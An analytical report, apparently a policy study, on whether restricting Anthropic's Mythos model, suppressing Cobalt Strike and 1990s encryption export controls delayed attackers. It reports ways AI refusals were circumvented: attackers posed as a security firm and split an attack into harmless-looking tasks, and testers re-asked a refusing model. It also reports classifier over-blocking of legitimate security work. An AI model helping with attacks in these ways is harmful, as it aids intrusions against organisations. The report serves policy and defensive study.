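Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company went from considering no existing safeguard sufficient to selling a public version. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Fortune that the timing was largely due to growing confidence in the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

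### How far ahead the model was

The value of the restriction depends on what attackers could have used instead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a publicly available model released at about the same time, was about three months ahead of the trend.

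Some commentators had seen little difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this was partly because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was similar, and partly because they had relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum. On harder tests, the finished model outperforms its substitutes. The last column below shows how much misuse would disappear if attackers had to use the weaker model, counting success on each test as misuse.

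| Test | Mythos | Substitute | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated company network ("The Last Ones"), complete takeovers | Preview: 6 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | 50% |
| Second simulated network ("Cooling Tower"), complete takeovers | Preview: 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5: 0 of 10 | 100% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits for a browser component | Preview: 16–18 of 41 | GPT-5.5: 1–2 of 41 | about 90% |
| ExploitGym, full exploits | Preview: 157 of 898 | GPT-5.5: 120 of 898 | 24% |
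| CyScenarioBench, complete attacks | Mythos 5: 36.7% | Opus 4.8: 16.6% | 55% |

The network results come from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. With only ten attempts per model, a gap of six to three could easily be chance. The networks also had no defenders, and the attacker started with a foothold inside. The ExploitBench counts appear in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester.

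The ExploitBench and ExploitGym results may differ because ExploitBench leaves a program's standard defences on, whereas Epoch AI describes the ExploitGym runs as having them off. If that is the reason, Mythos Preview's lead was largest where a target was well protected. In the last row of the table, Opus 4.8 completes nearly half as many attacks as Mythos 5. This matters for Fable 5, which passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Even if the classifier flagged every attack, the attacker could still use Opus 4.8 for these attacks, unless Opus 4.8 refused.

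### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations rose to 2.4 times their 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was paying for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The test on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, supports that suspicion. Several AI scanners had already examined its code, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". But according to the essay on whether Mythos is overstated, curl is unusually well checked and does far less than a browser or an operating system, so it has fewer flaws left to find. The essay also cites XBOW,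 the security company whose practice websites appeared in the ablations. XBOW had access to the model and judged it substantially better than its predecessors at finding possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

Firefox has the clearest figures for repairs. Its developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, more than in the previous 15 months combined, and the essay attributes 271 of them to Mythos Preview. Winsome Marketing, citing The Hacker News, reports that the whole programme had found more than 10,000 apparently serious flaws by June, of which reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as serious, but these figures don't show how many were fixed.

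The restriction did not cause all of these repairs. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, Mozilla could still have run it on Firefox. But attackers could have searched the same code at the same time, and they would have needed only one flaw that Mozilla had not yet fixed. The restriction therefore helped most with software whose owners were in the programme and could send out fixes quickly, and least with software whose owners were outside it.

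### Did small open models find the same flaws?

If cheap models that anyone can download could do what Mythos Preview did, the restriction achieved little. Fort made roughly this argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, within days of the announcement. He showed eight small or inexpensive models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens, recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of them also fully explained the much subtler 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

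Fort gave the models a lot of help by showing them only the function that contained the flaw and, for OpenBSD, adding a hint about which behaviour to consider. When he later showed them the corrected FreeBSD code, only one model reliably identified it as safe, and the others often still reported the flaw. Fort stated most of these limits himself, but people who cited his results often left them out.

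Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing mattered. The company gave five models, three of them leading commercial ones, the whole file containing each flaw. In eight attempts per model, none gave a complete and correct account of either flaw. When given only the relevant function, all three commercial models identified the FreeBSD flaw every time, so the difficult part was finding the right few lines.

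Fort replied in *System Over Model* that software can do the narrowing. He describes a simple scanner that sends every file of a program to a cheap model, one at a time, and then has the model re-check its own findings, so nobody has to know where to look. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, five of six models found it in at least two of three runs, and all but one never reported it in the corrected version. He then scanned the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. This produced hundreds of alarms, and a closer look at the 30 or 40 most promising found several real new bugs. All of this cost under $100.

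*System Over Model, Tested*, by the outside researcher clearbluejar, repeated the experiment with two open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card. In a first scan of about 50 files, both models seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw. In repeat runs on the relevant file, one model found it 17 times out of 17, and the other kept it through the re-checking stage in 11 of 14 tries. False alarms were the bigger problem. Of 30 findings that the first scan reported as valid, only one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. clearbluejar then added a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the 30 findings to five.

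So a framework can make up for much of the difference between models in finding flaws, at least familiar ones. The FreeBSD flaw was a textbook error, and in the second article Fort does not claim to have found the OpenBSD one. Someone still has to sort the findings. Mythos Preview reduced that work because it could often write a working exploit, which proves that a flaw is real.

None of the small models wrote a working exploit in these experiments, and nobody asked them to try one on a real system. AISLE, which Fort founded, says it does not claim to have matched Mythos on exploits. The dispute is therefore narrower than it first appeared, because both sides accept that cheap models can help find flaws, and the restriction mainly kept attackers from using Mythos to write exploits.

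Almost everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. AISLE sells a product that finds and fixes flaws without depending on any one model, and the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier, who called the Mythos announcement marketing, advises the company. Semgrep sells code scanners and discloses that it receives a grant from OpenAI (Semgrep, 2026). Anthropic benefits when people believe its models are exceptionally powerful.

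### How attackers get a model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a handful of decisions. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, treats the case as the point at which AI went from assisting hackers to carrying out the operation.

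The attackers' framework connected Claude mostly to ordinary open-source security tools. They got Claude to cooperate by posing as a legitimate security firm and splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The model was the component they could not have made themselves, and they got access to it by opening accounts. Anthropic could see the activity because it hosted the model. It banned the accounts, but by then the attackers had already broken into some of their targets.

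People who can't or won't open their own accounts can steal access or buy it from a reseller, as some users of ARTEX did. A reseller can spread many customers' requests across a changing set of accounts, so the provider sees the accounts but not the customers using them. When the provider bans an account, the reseller only has to pay for a new one. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as attackers combined automated tools with illicitly resold access or cheap open models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026).

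A stolen Fable 5 account is of limited use, because the classifiers check requests no matter who is using the account. A thief who wants the unrestricted model needs an account that belongs to one of the vetted organisations. There are far fewer of these accounts, and their owners are mostly large companies with security teams.

People can use open-weight models without an account. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the cost of one long attack on "The Last Ones". A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far into the network than the others, but an attacker with thousands of poorly defended targets may prefer about 70 attempts with V4-Pro to one better attempt with Opus for the same money. V4-Pro occasionally refused to help, but the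 testers got around this by asking again.

These cheaper models are enough for many crimes. The National Cyber Security Centre said that the attacks it had seen were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Withholding Mythos Preview does little to prevent such attacks. It matters for targets that have installed their updates and set up their defences properly, because attacking them requires an unknown flaw and a difficult exploit.

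### Why a model is hard to replace, and for how long

Hugging Face's team rebuilt a planner in a day from public parts, and one experienced developer wrote ARTEX. By contrast, training a model like Mythos Preview takes thousands of specialised processors, months of work and more money than any criminal group is likely to spend. Outsiders could not copy it as they copied ARTEX, because Anthropic never published the weights. Most attackers were therefore effectively unable to make a substitute themselves.

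However, they only had to wait for another developer to release an equally good model, and models were improving quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

Other companies' hosted models are the first possible substitutes. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, its rivals should have caught up by about November 2026, with a plausible range of July 2026 to May 2027. They probably have. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), dated 1 December, two OpenAI models took over a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security than "The Last Ones", and its designers had not planned any way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. AISI tested these models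 without the safeguards that are on for the public.

As with search tools, once several companies sell models this capable, an attacker can go to whichever has the weakest safeguards.

Open-weight models are a more serious substitute because nobody can monitor or block their users. In July AISI found that the best of them performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry's newer analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index.

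When an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview depends on whether open models make the same sudden jumps as closed ones. If they do, and stay four to seven months behind the best closed model, one should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If they instead stay four to seven months behind the older trend, which Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of, the match would come 11 to 14 months after April 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump.

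Exploit-writing may take longer than the average suggests. Kimi K3, a Chinese model tested in July, was well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured this with ExploitBench, one of the tests on which Mythos Preview had its largest lead over GPT-5.5.

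Anthropic's decision probably kept this level of exploit-writing away from unmonitored attackers for between four months and a little over a year. The nine weeks of full restriction account for only part of that time. Most of it depends on Fable 5's classifiers continuing to work and on other companies keeping safeguards on comparable models. Even four months is much longer than the one day for which ARTEX's withdrawal left people without a widely available copy.

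Many defenders may still need longer than a few months. Epoch AI expects that wide access to such models would force organisations to install fixes much faster than they do now, and that is a short time for thousands of them to change how they work.

### Vetted access and its critics

Project Glasswing is an example of what IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls differential access. Defenders get a capability first, in the hope that they can use it before attackers have anything similar. OpenAI has its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

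*GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows one thing defenders can do with such models. Engineers had an OpenAI security model look for flaws in zlib, a compression library that experts have reviewed for decades. The model concluded that rereading the code would be a waste of effort, so it built software to bombard the library with unusual inputs, and found new flaws. Earlier models given the same goal tended to read the code and flag whatever looked suspicious.

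The programmes also leave out some independent security testers. CovertSwarm, whose staff attack clients' systems with permission, complains that Fable 5's classifiers catch far more than real attacks. It says a general office worker hardly notices that they affect 5% of sessions, but "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job". Anthropic acknowledges that it set the classifiers cautiously and that they sometimes block harmless requests. An independent tester without approval therefore often gets answers from the old model despite paying for the new one.

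Fort objects to the whole approach. "You don't make software safer by hiding the tools that find its flaws," he writes, and he thinks defence should not depend on one model, company or coalition. His results support him well on finding flaws, since the maintainers of a small project can already do much of that with cheap models, but they are a weaker argument for releasing a model that also writes exploits. Fort says that defenders need exploits less often than they need reliable reports and fixes. Withholding the ability to write exploits therefore hinders defenders less than it hinders attackers.

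Anthropic has tried to address some of these complaints. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations at the launch and let maintainers apply for access. On 6 October it replaced its single approval scheme for security professionals with three tiers, all of which have less blocking than the public faces. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a tier called Specialized Access.

Wider access makes vetting harder. Anthropic could check about fifty well-known organisations one by one, but a scheme open to any qualified professional requires vetting strangers, including people who work alone or in countries where records are hard to verify. Approved accounts can also be stolen or resold, and they are worth more than ordinary ones because they have weaker safeguards.

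Defenders who fail the checks, or whose requests a classifier blocks, can use open-weight models, as attackers do. Hugging Face used them when an AI agent attacked its systems in July 2026. The Decoder reports that the models helped the company fend off the attack, though it took considerable effort.

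## Cobalt Strike: a sustained campaign against stolen copies

Anthropic never let outsiders download Mythos Preview, so it had no copies to recover. By contrast, criminals have used stolen copies of Cobalt Strike, the software company Fortra's program for penetration testers, for about ten years. Since 2023, Fortra, Microsoft and several police forces have been trying to shut those copies down. The campaign began before the AI attack frameworks appeared and has lasted long enough for independent trackers to tally the tools attackers were using.

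Cobalt Strike is for the stage after a break-in. The tester gets a small program called Beacon onto a computer, for example by persuading an employee to open an attachment. Beacon then contacts the tester's control server and carries out the instructions it finds there, such as copying files or installing more software. A criminal can use the same functions to steal data and install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In an AI agent, Cobalt Strike would be one of the tools, but people planned most of these attacks.

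Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and Fortra bought it in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that Fortra vets its customers and requires them to accept limits on use and comply with export controls. But the seller used to offer a trial version for immediate download. According to Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, criminals cracked the trial by disabling its licence check and offered copies on dark-web markets. The program's source code later leaked too.

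The UK's National Crime Agency says that pirated copies of Cobalt Strike became the "go-to" intrusion tool from the mid-2010s. Legal versions come with training guides and videos, so criminals needed little skill or money to use the pirated ones. Microsoft estimated that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. It also linked the ransomware families associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in at least 19 countries, though some of those attacks may not have involved Cobalt Strike.

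### Court orders and police raids

On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, an association through which health organisations share warnings, to disrupt the servers behind the cracked copies. Their case included copyright claims because criminals had altered and abused both Fortra's and Microsoft's code. The order let them ask internet providers to take servers offline. It also let Microsoft take over the servers' internet addresses. Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals* explains that this frees infected computers from the criminals' control.

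Microsoft expected the criminals to move to new hosts, so it planned to seek a permanent injunction and carry out repeated takedowns. One of its executives called this approach "advanced persistent disruption" in TechTarget's *Microsoft, Fortra get court order to disrupt Cobalt Strike* (2023).

The National Crime Agency then led a police operation, called Morpheus, in the last week of June 2024, after more than two and a half years of work. The agency and its partners targeted 690 installations at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and by the end of the week 593 of them (86%) were offline. Police took down some servers, and hosting companies removed others after receiving notices. The agency counted the 593 addresses itself, from its own list, and the count does not show how many attackers rented another server the following week and installed the same software on it.

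In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported a much larger effect, an 80% fall over two years in the number of unauthorised copies observed in use. According to ITPro, this was the number observed daily. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domain names and reduced the average time between finding a server and getting it taken down to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

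### Checking the 80% figure

Fortra published the percentage without the underlying counts or its counting method, and it has an interest in showing that its product is under control. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks malicious servers, independently reported a 41% fall in the misuse of Cobalt Strike in its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024), compared with a 6% fall in malicious control servers of all kinds. Morpheus began only a week before that period ended, so it can't explain much of the fall, but the takedowns under the court order might.

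However, Spamhaus still found 4,107 Cobalt Strike control servers in the first half of 2025, more than for any other malicious program. An 80% fall to that number would mean there were about 20,500 in the first half of 2023, but Spamhaus' published totals imply only about 16,700 malicious control servers of every kind in that period. Unless Spamhaus' coverage changed a great deal, its six-month count of Cobalt Strike servers cannot have fallen by 80%.

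Both organisations could still be right, because they measure different things. Fortra's figure is for copies visible on a given day, while Spamhaus counts all the servers it finds in six months. Suppose attackers set up ten new servers a day and each lasts 35 days, so about 350 are online on a typical day. If faster takedowns cut the average life to seven days, only 70 are online, a fall of 80%, even though attackers are setting up as many servers as before.

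Recorded Future also saw no collapse in Cobalt Strike use. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounted for just over half of the control servers linked to penetration-testing tools, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The company attributes the drop partly to a slight decline in Cobalt Strike and partly to its own decision to track more rival tools, which lowers Cobalt Strike's share even if its use stays the same.

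Three years after the court order, Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) recorded 1,110 Cobalt Strike servers, 68% fewer than in the previous six months and the steepest drop since Spamhaus began tracking the program. Spamhaus does not know whether the drop came from takedowns, attackers choosing to switch to other tools, or both. Action by hosting companies may also have contributed, since the number of malicious control servers of all kinds in China fell by 58% in the same period. Cobalt Strike was still one of the ten leading malware families in Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026).

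### Where the attackers went

The main alternative to Cobalt Strike in Spamhaus' data is Sliver, a free, open-source framework that does much the same job. Havoc is another free framework. The table combines the 2026 report with the earlier counts in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update July to December 2025*. The subtotals are sums of the published figures.

| Control servers found | Jan–Jun 2025 | Jul–Dec 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
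|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 4,107 | 3,451 | 1,110 |
| Sliver | 1,177 | 1,904 | 3,008 |
| Havoc | 458 | 515 | 357 |
| These three together | 5,742 | 5,870 | 4,475 |
| All other malicious control servers | 11,516 | 15,555 | 10,477 |

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of Cobalt Strike servers fell by 2,997 and the number of Sliver servers rose by 1,831, equal to 61% of the Cobalt Strike decline. This suggests large-scale substitution, although server counts can't show whether the same people switched. Some Sliver users may be newcomers who would have chosen it anyway.

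It is harder to tell whether total use of such tools fell. Over the year, the three frameworks together lost 22% of their servers, while all other malicious programs lost 9%, which suggests that some attackers gave up a framework without adopting another. But if the comparison starts in the second half of 2025, the frameworks lost 24%, less than the 33% lost by other programs, so something was reducing malicious servers generally in that period.

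Part of the apparent fall could also be due to users switching to tools that Spamhaus' table leaves out. The table lists only the 20 most common programs, and the last of them had 65 servers in early 2026. It doesn't include Mythic, an open-source framework, or Brute Ratel, a commercial rival to Cobalt Strike. If former Cobalt Strike users had spread out over a dozen less common tools, most of them would have dropped out of the table even though they were still carrying out attacks.

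Recorded Future tracks more of these tools and found a different pattern. In 2025 Metasploit, a free framework, came second with over 10% of the servers, and Mythic kept its position. Sliver lost fifth place to RedGuard in the same year that Spamhaus saw Sliver growing quickly. The two trackers detect servers in different ways. Recorded Future's figures also include some authorised tests, and it warns that its counts from different years are not fully comparable. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike and Sliver were still dominant in 2025. The evidence for a large move to Sliver in 2026 therefore comes mainly from one source. None of the three companies found that attackers had stopped using this kind of tool.

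Switching was probably easy for many groups because they already had more than one tool. The DFIR Report's *From a Single Click* (2025) describes an intrusion of nearly two months in which the attackers used both Brute Ratel and Cobalt Strike, along with other malware. Taking down their Cobalt Strike server would not have locked them out. Brute Ratel's maker had also tried to limit its tool to paying customers, but that tool too leaked and circulated on criminal forums.

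### Less use and less harm

A fall in the number of Cobalt Strike servers may not reduce the number of victims much, because attackers can switch to other programs. Suppose that 100 attackers use Cobalt Strike and half of them succeed. After a series of takedowns, 68 switch to a rival program, and 45% of those succeed. The other 32 keep using Cobalt Strike and succeed as often as before. Use of Cobalt Strike has fallen by 68%, but successful attacks have fallen only from 50 to about 47, or 7%. If 17 of the 68 give up instead of switching, successful attacks fall by 22%.

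The real figures for harm are unknown. Microsoft's count of 68 healthcare attacks could have been a baseline, but Fortra's progress report gives no later count, only the statement that criminals abuse the tools "far less often" than before. Recorded Future tries to identify organisations whose computers contacted the control servers. In 2025, Cobalt Strike, its variants and Sliver accounted for about 67% of the victim events it linked to penetration-testing tools. This percentage shows which tools attackers used, but not whether there were more victims than in the previous year. Even a full count of victims would not measure how severe the harm was, because it would count a blocked intrusion the same as an attack that closed a hospital.

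Takedowns can reduce harm even if every attacker eventually switches. When a control server goes offline, the attacker may lose contact with computers that Beacon has already infected. Christopher Glyer, a Microsoft security researcher, pointed out that criminals reuse servers for several victims, so one takedown can interrupt several attacks. An intruder who needs weeks to explore a network and steal data is also worse off if each server lasts only a few days. Fortra's faster takedowns may therefore have helped victims even if attackers set up just as many servers.

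Attackers who switch tools also face extra work and risk. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's popularity partly to its ease of use, its many functions and how many criminals know it well. Those who move to Sliver have to learn new software and rewrite the scripts and instructions they share with partners. They may make mistakes that expose them, particularly at first. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, expected the court action to strain criminals' resources and create distrust among them, but not to stop their operations. For example, a buyer who can't tell whether a pirated copy still works has a reason to doubt the seller.

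Switching tools is hardest in the first weeks or months. A group has to train its members on Sliver only once, and other criminals can learn from its instructions. The benefit of disruption may therefore shrink even while the number of Cobalt Strike servers stays low. Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) observed that police action against malicious servers often had only a temporary effect.

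The campaign could make attacks easier or harder to detect. Defenders spent years learning to recognise Cobalt Strike's servers and network traffic. When attackers switch tools, some of that knowledge stops being useful, and security teams have to write and test new detection rules. One dominant tool is also easier to study than ten less common ones. Until defenders catch up, a company with good protection against Cobalt Strike may have little against its replacement.

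But Cobalt Strike was never easy to detect, because users can disguise its traffic with settings called malleable profiles. The most common profile imitates jQuery, code used on millions of ordinary websites. Recorded Future identified victims of that profile in 82 countries in 2025. Sliver's code is public, so defenders can search all of it for features that are hard to disguise. If they do this quickly, the move to Sliver could make some attackers easier to catch. Older cracked copies of Cobalt Strike may also be easier to catch, because Fortra has changed newer versions to block the methods criminals used to crack the old ones.

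### What Fortra could do that ARTEX's developer could not

Fortra owns Cobalt Strike and never gave the public permission to copy it, whereas ARTEX's licence let other people keep sharing the code after Autumn-27 took down the repository. Fortra can therefore demand that file-sharing sites remove cracked copies. It repeats its notices until they do, then monitors the sites in case the copies reappear.

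The court order and the police operation covered control servers as well as the sites where people download the software. Someone can keep a stolen copy on a private computer indefinitely, but to use it in an attack they normally need a control server that the victim's computer can reach. Even after criminals have obtained the program, investigators can look for these servers and hosting companies can disconnect them. Authorities could pursue the servers that run ARTEX in the same way.

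Both methods have to be repeated, which is expensive. Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC have had to continue their enforcement for years, and Morpheus needed police forces from several countries to disable 593 installations. Fortra has since automated some of its takedown work, which should make it cheaper to act against each new server. A volunteer who publishes an attack framework is unlikely to have the money or legal staff for a similar campaign.

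Vetting buyers can also hinder defenders. An unnamed commentator in Vumetric's *Europol nukes nearly 600 IP addresses in Cobalt Strike crackdown* (2024) criticised Cobalt Strike's previous owner for restricting cybersecurity companies' purchases of the program. A company that cannot buy a tool criminals already have will find it harder to test whether its own products detect that tool.

A seller also has to protect its own systems. In December 2026 Fortra took its download server offline and revoked all current licence keys after what it called an "AI-driven cybersecurity event". Harrison (2026), in *Cobalt Strike 4.13.1 and License Reissuance*, announced a new version that rejects the old keys and said Fortra believed the download packages and customer information were unaffected. Legitimate customers could not download the software for several days. Installations of the previous version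 keep working until their licences expire, so even the owner cannot immediately switch off copies on other people's machines. Replacing the keys also doesn't affect old cracked copies, which no longer check for a valid key.

Sliver's developers could not bring the same copyright claim as Fortra against criminals who use their tool, because Sliver is open source and the criminals' copies are legal. Courts and police can still act against servers used for crime, and Microsoft might have a claim if attackers misuse Microsoft code. But a new case would have to be based on the crimes or the misused code.

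## Encryption removed from exported software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the US government tried to prevent the export of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. American developers responded by exporting software with the encryption missing or weakened. This is the closest precedent for withholding one component of an AI agent.

US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so exporters needed the State Department's permission. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives two purposes for the rules: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign governments and criminals. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would gradually lose this ability anyway,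 so it is fairer to judge the rules by how long they delayed the spread than by whether they prevented it.

### Bones and eBones

Kerberos, which MIT developed in the 1980s, is a system for logging in to computers on a network. A central server and each user share a secret key based on the user's password. The server sends a message encrypted with that key, and users prove who they are by decrypting it, so they don't have to send their password to every machine. The encryption used DES, a widely published American standard.

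MIT put Kerberos online in early 1989. The release notice, Kohl's *MIT Athena Kerberos Authentication System available for FTP*, made exporters responsible for getting a licence. Antti Louko, a programmer in Finland, had just published free DES encryption routines. On 4 March, the Kerberos developer Clifford Neuman (1989) asked in *Export of Kerberos* whether MIT could get around the licence requirement by exporting Kerberos without encryption and telling recipients to get the missing part from Finland.

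Saltzer's reply, *Export of Kerberos* (1989), explained that MIT had already put that idea to its lawyers. There were known DES routines from Switzerland, Germany, England and Australia. But Kerberos with only the DES routines left out appeared to fall into another category that was just as tightly controlled, "ancillary encryption control equipment". MIT therefore planned to remove the calls too, which were the lines where Kerberos passed data to the encryption routines. Foreign users could then no longer simply add a compatible set of routines, because someone would first have to work out where each call belonged.

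Two days after Saltzer's message, Salz (1989) reported in *USA-free DES code available* that Louko's routines were designed to fit Kerberos and that dozens of sites around the world already stored them. A substitute for the encryption routines was therefore circulating before MIT had finished removing the originals.

MIT called the stripped version Bones. Its version number, 900104, suggests a date of 4 January 1990. By May, MIT was selling it on tape for $400 to customers outside the United States. Mensch (1990), in *Project Athena software now available on tape!*, warned them that Bones was "not useful for authentication as supplied" and that they would have to add the DES calls themselves.

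Eric Young, at Bond University in Australia, restored the missing encryption. On 29 August 1990 he told MIT, in a message that Kohl (1990) forwarded as *Eric the Young: Bones at bu*, that he had a working version with encryption and would release it once he had finished two remaining programs. He released the finished version, eBones, two weeks later. *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)* (Oxbrow, 1990) contains Young's announcement and a list of the files. The patch that restored the encryption calls, together with the new DES routines, came to about 49 kilobytes compressed, or 7% of the complete package.

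The first eBones was an imperfect substitute. Young's DES routines were not yet compatible with MIT's, and he had tested the programs on only one type of computer because he was about to be busy with other work. But one programmer had rebuilt the missing component about eight months after the date in the version number, and anyone else could download it for free. According to the book chapter *Kerberos 4*, American export rules did not restrict the encryption in eBones because it came from outside the United States.

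In January 1994 the programmer and civil-liberties campaigner John Gilmore asked the State Department for a formal decision on Bones. He wrote that he published his request because the government did not reveal exactly what was exportable, so people held back more than they had to (Gilmore (1994), in *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones*). In less than three weeks, the State Department passed Bones to the Commerce Department, whose rules were much looser. Gilmore (1994), in *Commodity Jurisdiction success for Kerberos Bones!*, was not surprised, because MIT had removed everything that might upset the authorities. By then, people abroad had been able to get the complete system from Australia for more than three years.

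### Crypto with a hole

Software that contains no encryption but has an interface for adding it became known as "crypto with a hole". The formal name for this is an open cryptographic interface, which the US Commerce Department's *Encryption Policy Q&A* (2000) defines as one that lets customers or other parties insert their own encryption without help from the manufacturer.

The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control over products with a slot for an encryption module. The regulations did not mention such products, but the agencies regarded the ability to encrypt as latent in them. According to the National Research Council, they feared that American companies might export many programs with the same kind of slot, and that a foreign company might then sell one strong module that fitted them all. The regulators were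 trying to make such a substitute harder to attach.

Because the rule was unwritten, developers disagreed about what it covered. Mamros (1994), in *Re: Internationalizing Kerberos V5*, told other Kerberos users that a newer version could not be exported even without its DES code, because it still contained "hooks" for encryption. John Kohl, who had worked on Bones, replied that he didn't believe anyone had tested this with a formal request. His team had removed every encryption call to be "absolutely sure" of a favourable decision, which it received (Kohl (1994), in *Re: Internationalizing Kerberos V5*).

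Regulators considered products that only check users' identities harmless enough to export. Kerberos mainly did this, and only a small part of its code let users encrypt their communications. But the same DES routines did both jobs, so most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all of the encryption, and foreign users lost the login protection too.

The rule also discouraged the normal practice of keeping encryption in a separate module, where programmers can easily repair or replace it. One major company told the National Research Council that it was reluctant to do this because it feared that even an internal connection customers never saw might keep its product from passing review. The alternative was to mix the encryption into the rest of the code, which made it difficult to produce a second version for export.

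By 1996, several companies were building general-purpose interfaces that could accept modules for almost anything, including file compression, backups and encryption. Blocking these interfaces because they could accept encryption was hard to justify, since it would also block all their other uses. Regulators would face the same difficulty with the shared tool protocols in today's agents.

### Microsoft's signed modules

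Microsoft wanted to sell one version of Windows worldwide and still let customers add stronger encryption where the law allowed it. Its solution, CryptoAPI, let customers add separate encryption modules but restricted which modules Windows would load.

Applications such as e-mail programs sent encryption requests to Windows, which passed them to separate modules that encrypted the data. Before using a module, Windows checked that it carried Microsoft's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can verify. Microsoft kept the secret key and put the public key in every copy of Windows.

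A company that wanted a signature had to tell Microsoft where it would sell its module. If it would sell only in North America, Microsoft signed at once. Otherwise, Microsoft first confirmed that the company had export approval. *Microsoft offer to resolve "questions about NSA_key"* (Campbell, 2000) includes e-mails in which Microsoft's Scott Culp explained that a signature meant only that the paperwork was in order, not that anyone had checked the encryption. Microsoft's developer guide, *Getting CSPs Signed*, presents the signature mainly as protection against tampering and the export benefit as secondary.

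In June 1995 the government let Microsoft export Windows NT, including this interface and a basic module with weak encryption, under the looser Commerce Department rules. The arrangement appealed to both sides because hundreds of companies could write applications that used encryption without asking for permission, and regulators had to deal mainly with the few companies that made the modules.

The National Research Council warned that such a scheme would work only if the product enforced the check, nobody could easily bypass it, and the signing key stayed secret. The second condition, that nobody could easily bypass the check, failed. In September 1999 the company Cryptonym drew attention to a second public key in Windows, which Microsoft's programmers had labelled "NSAKEY". Most of the publicity was about whether this key gave the NSA a backdoor into Windows. Microsoft said the key was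 a backup in case an earthquake destroyed the first one, and Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, found the backdoor theory implausible because the NSA had much easier ways to get into Windows.

Cryptonym also said, in the statement reprinted in Linux Today's *Microsoft, the NSA, and You*, that users could replace the second key without changing any of Microsoft's original components. Windows would then accept strong encryption modules that Microsoft had never signed, so foreign companies could supply them without anyone's approval.

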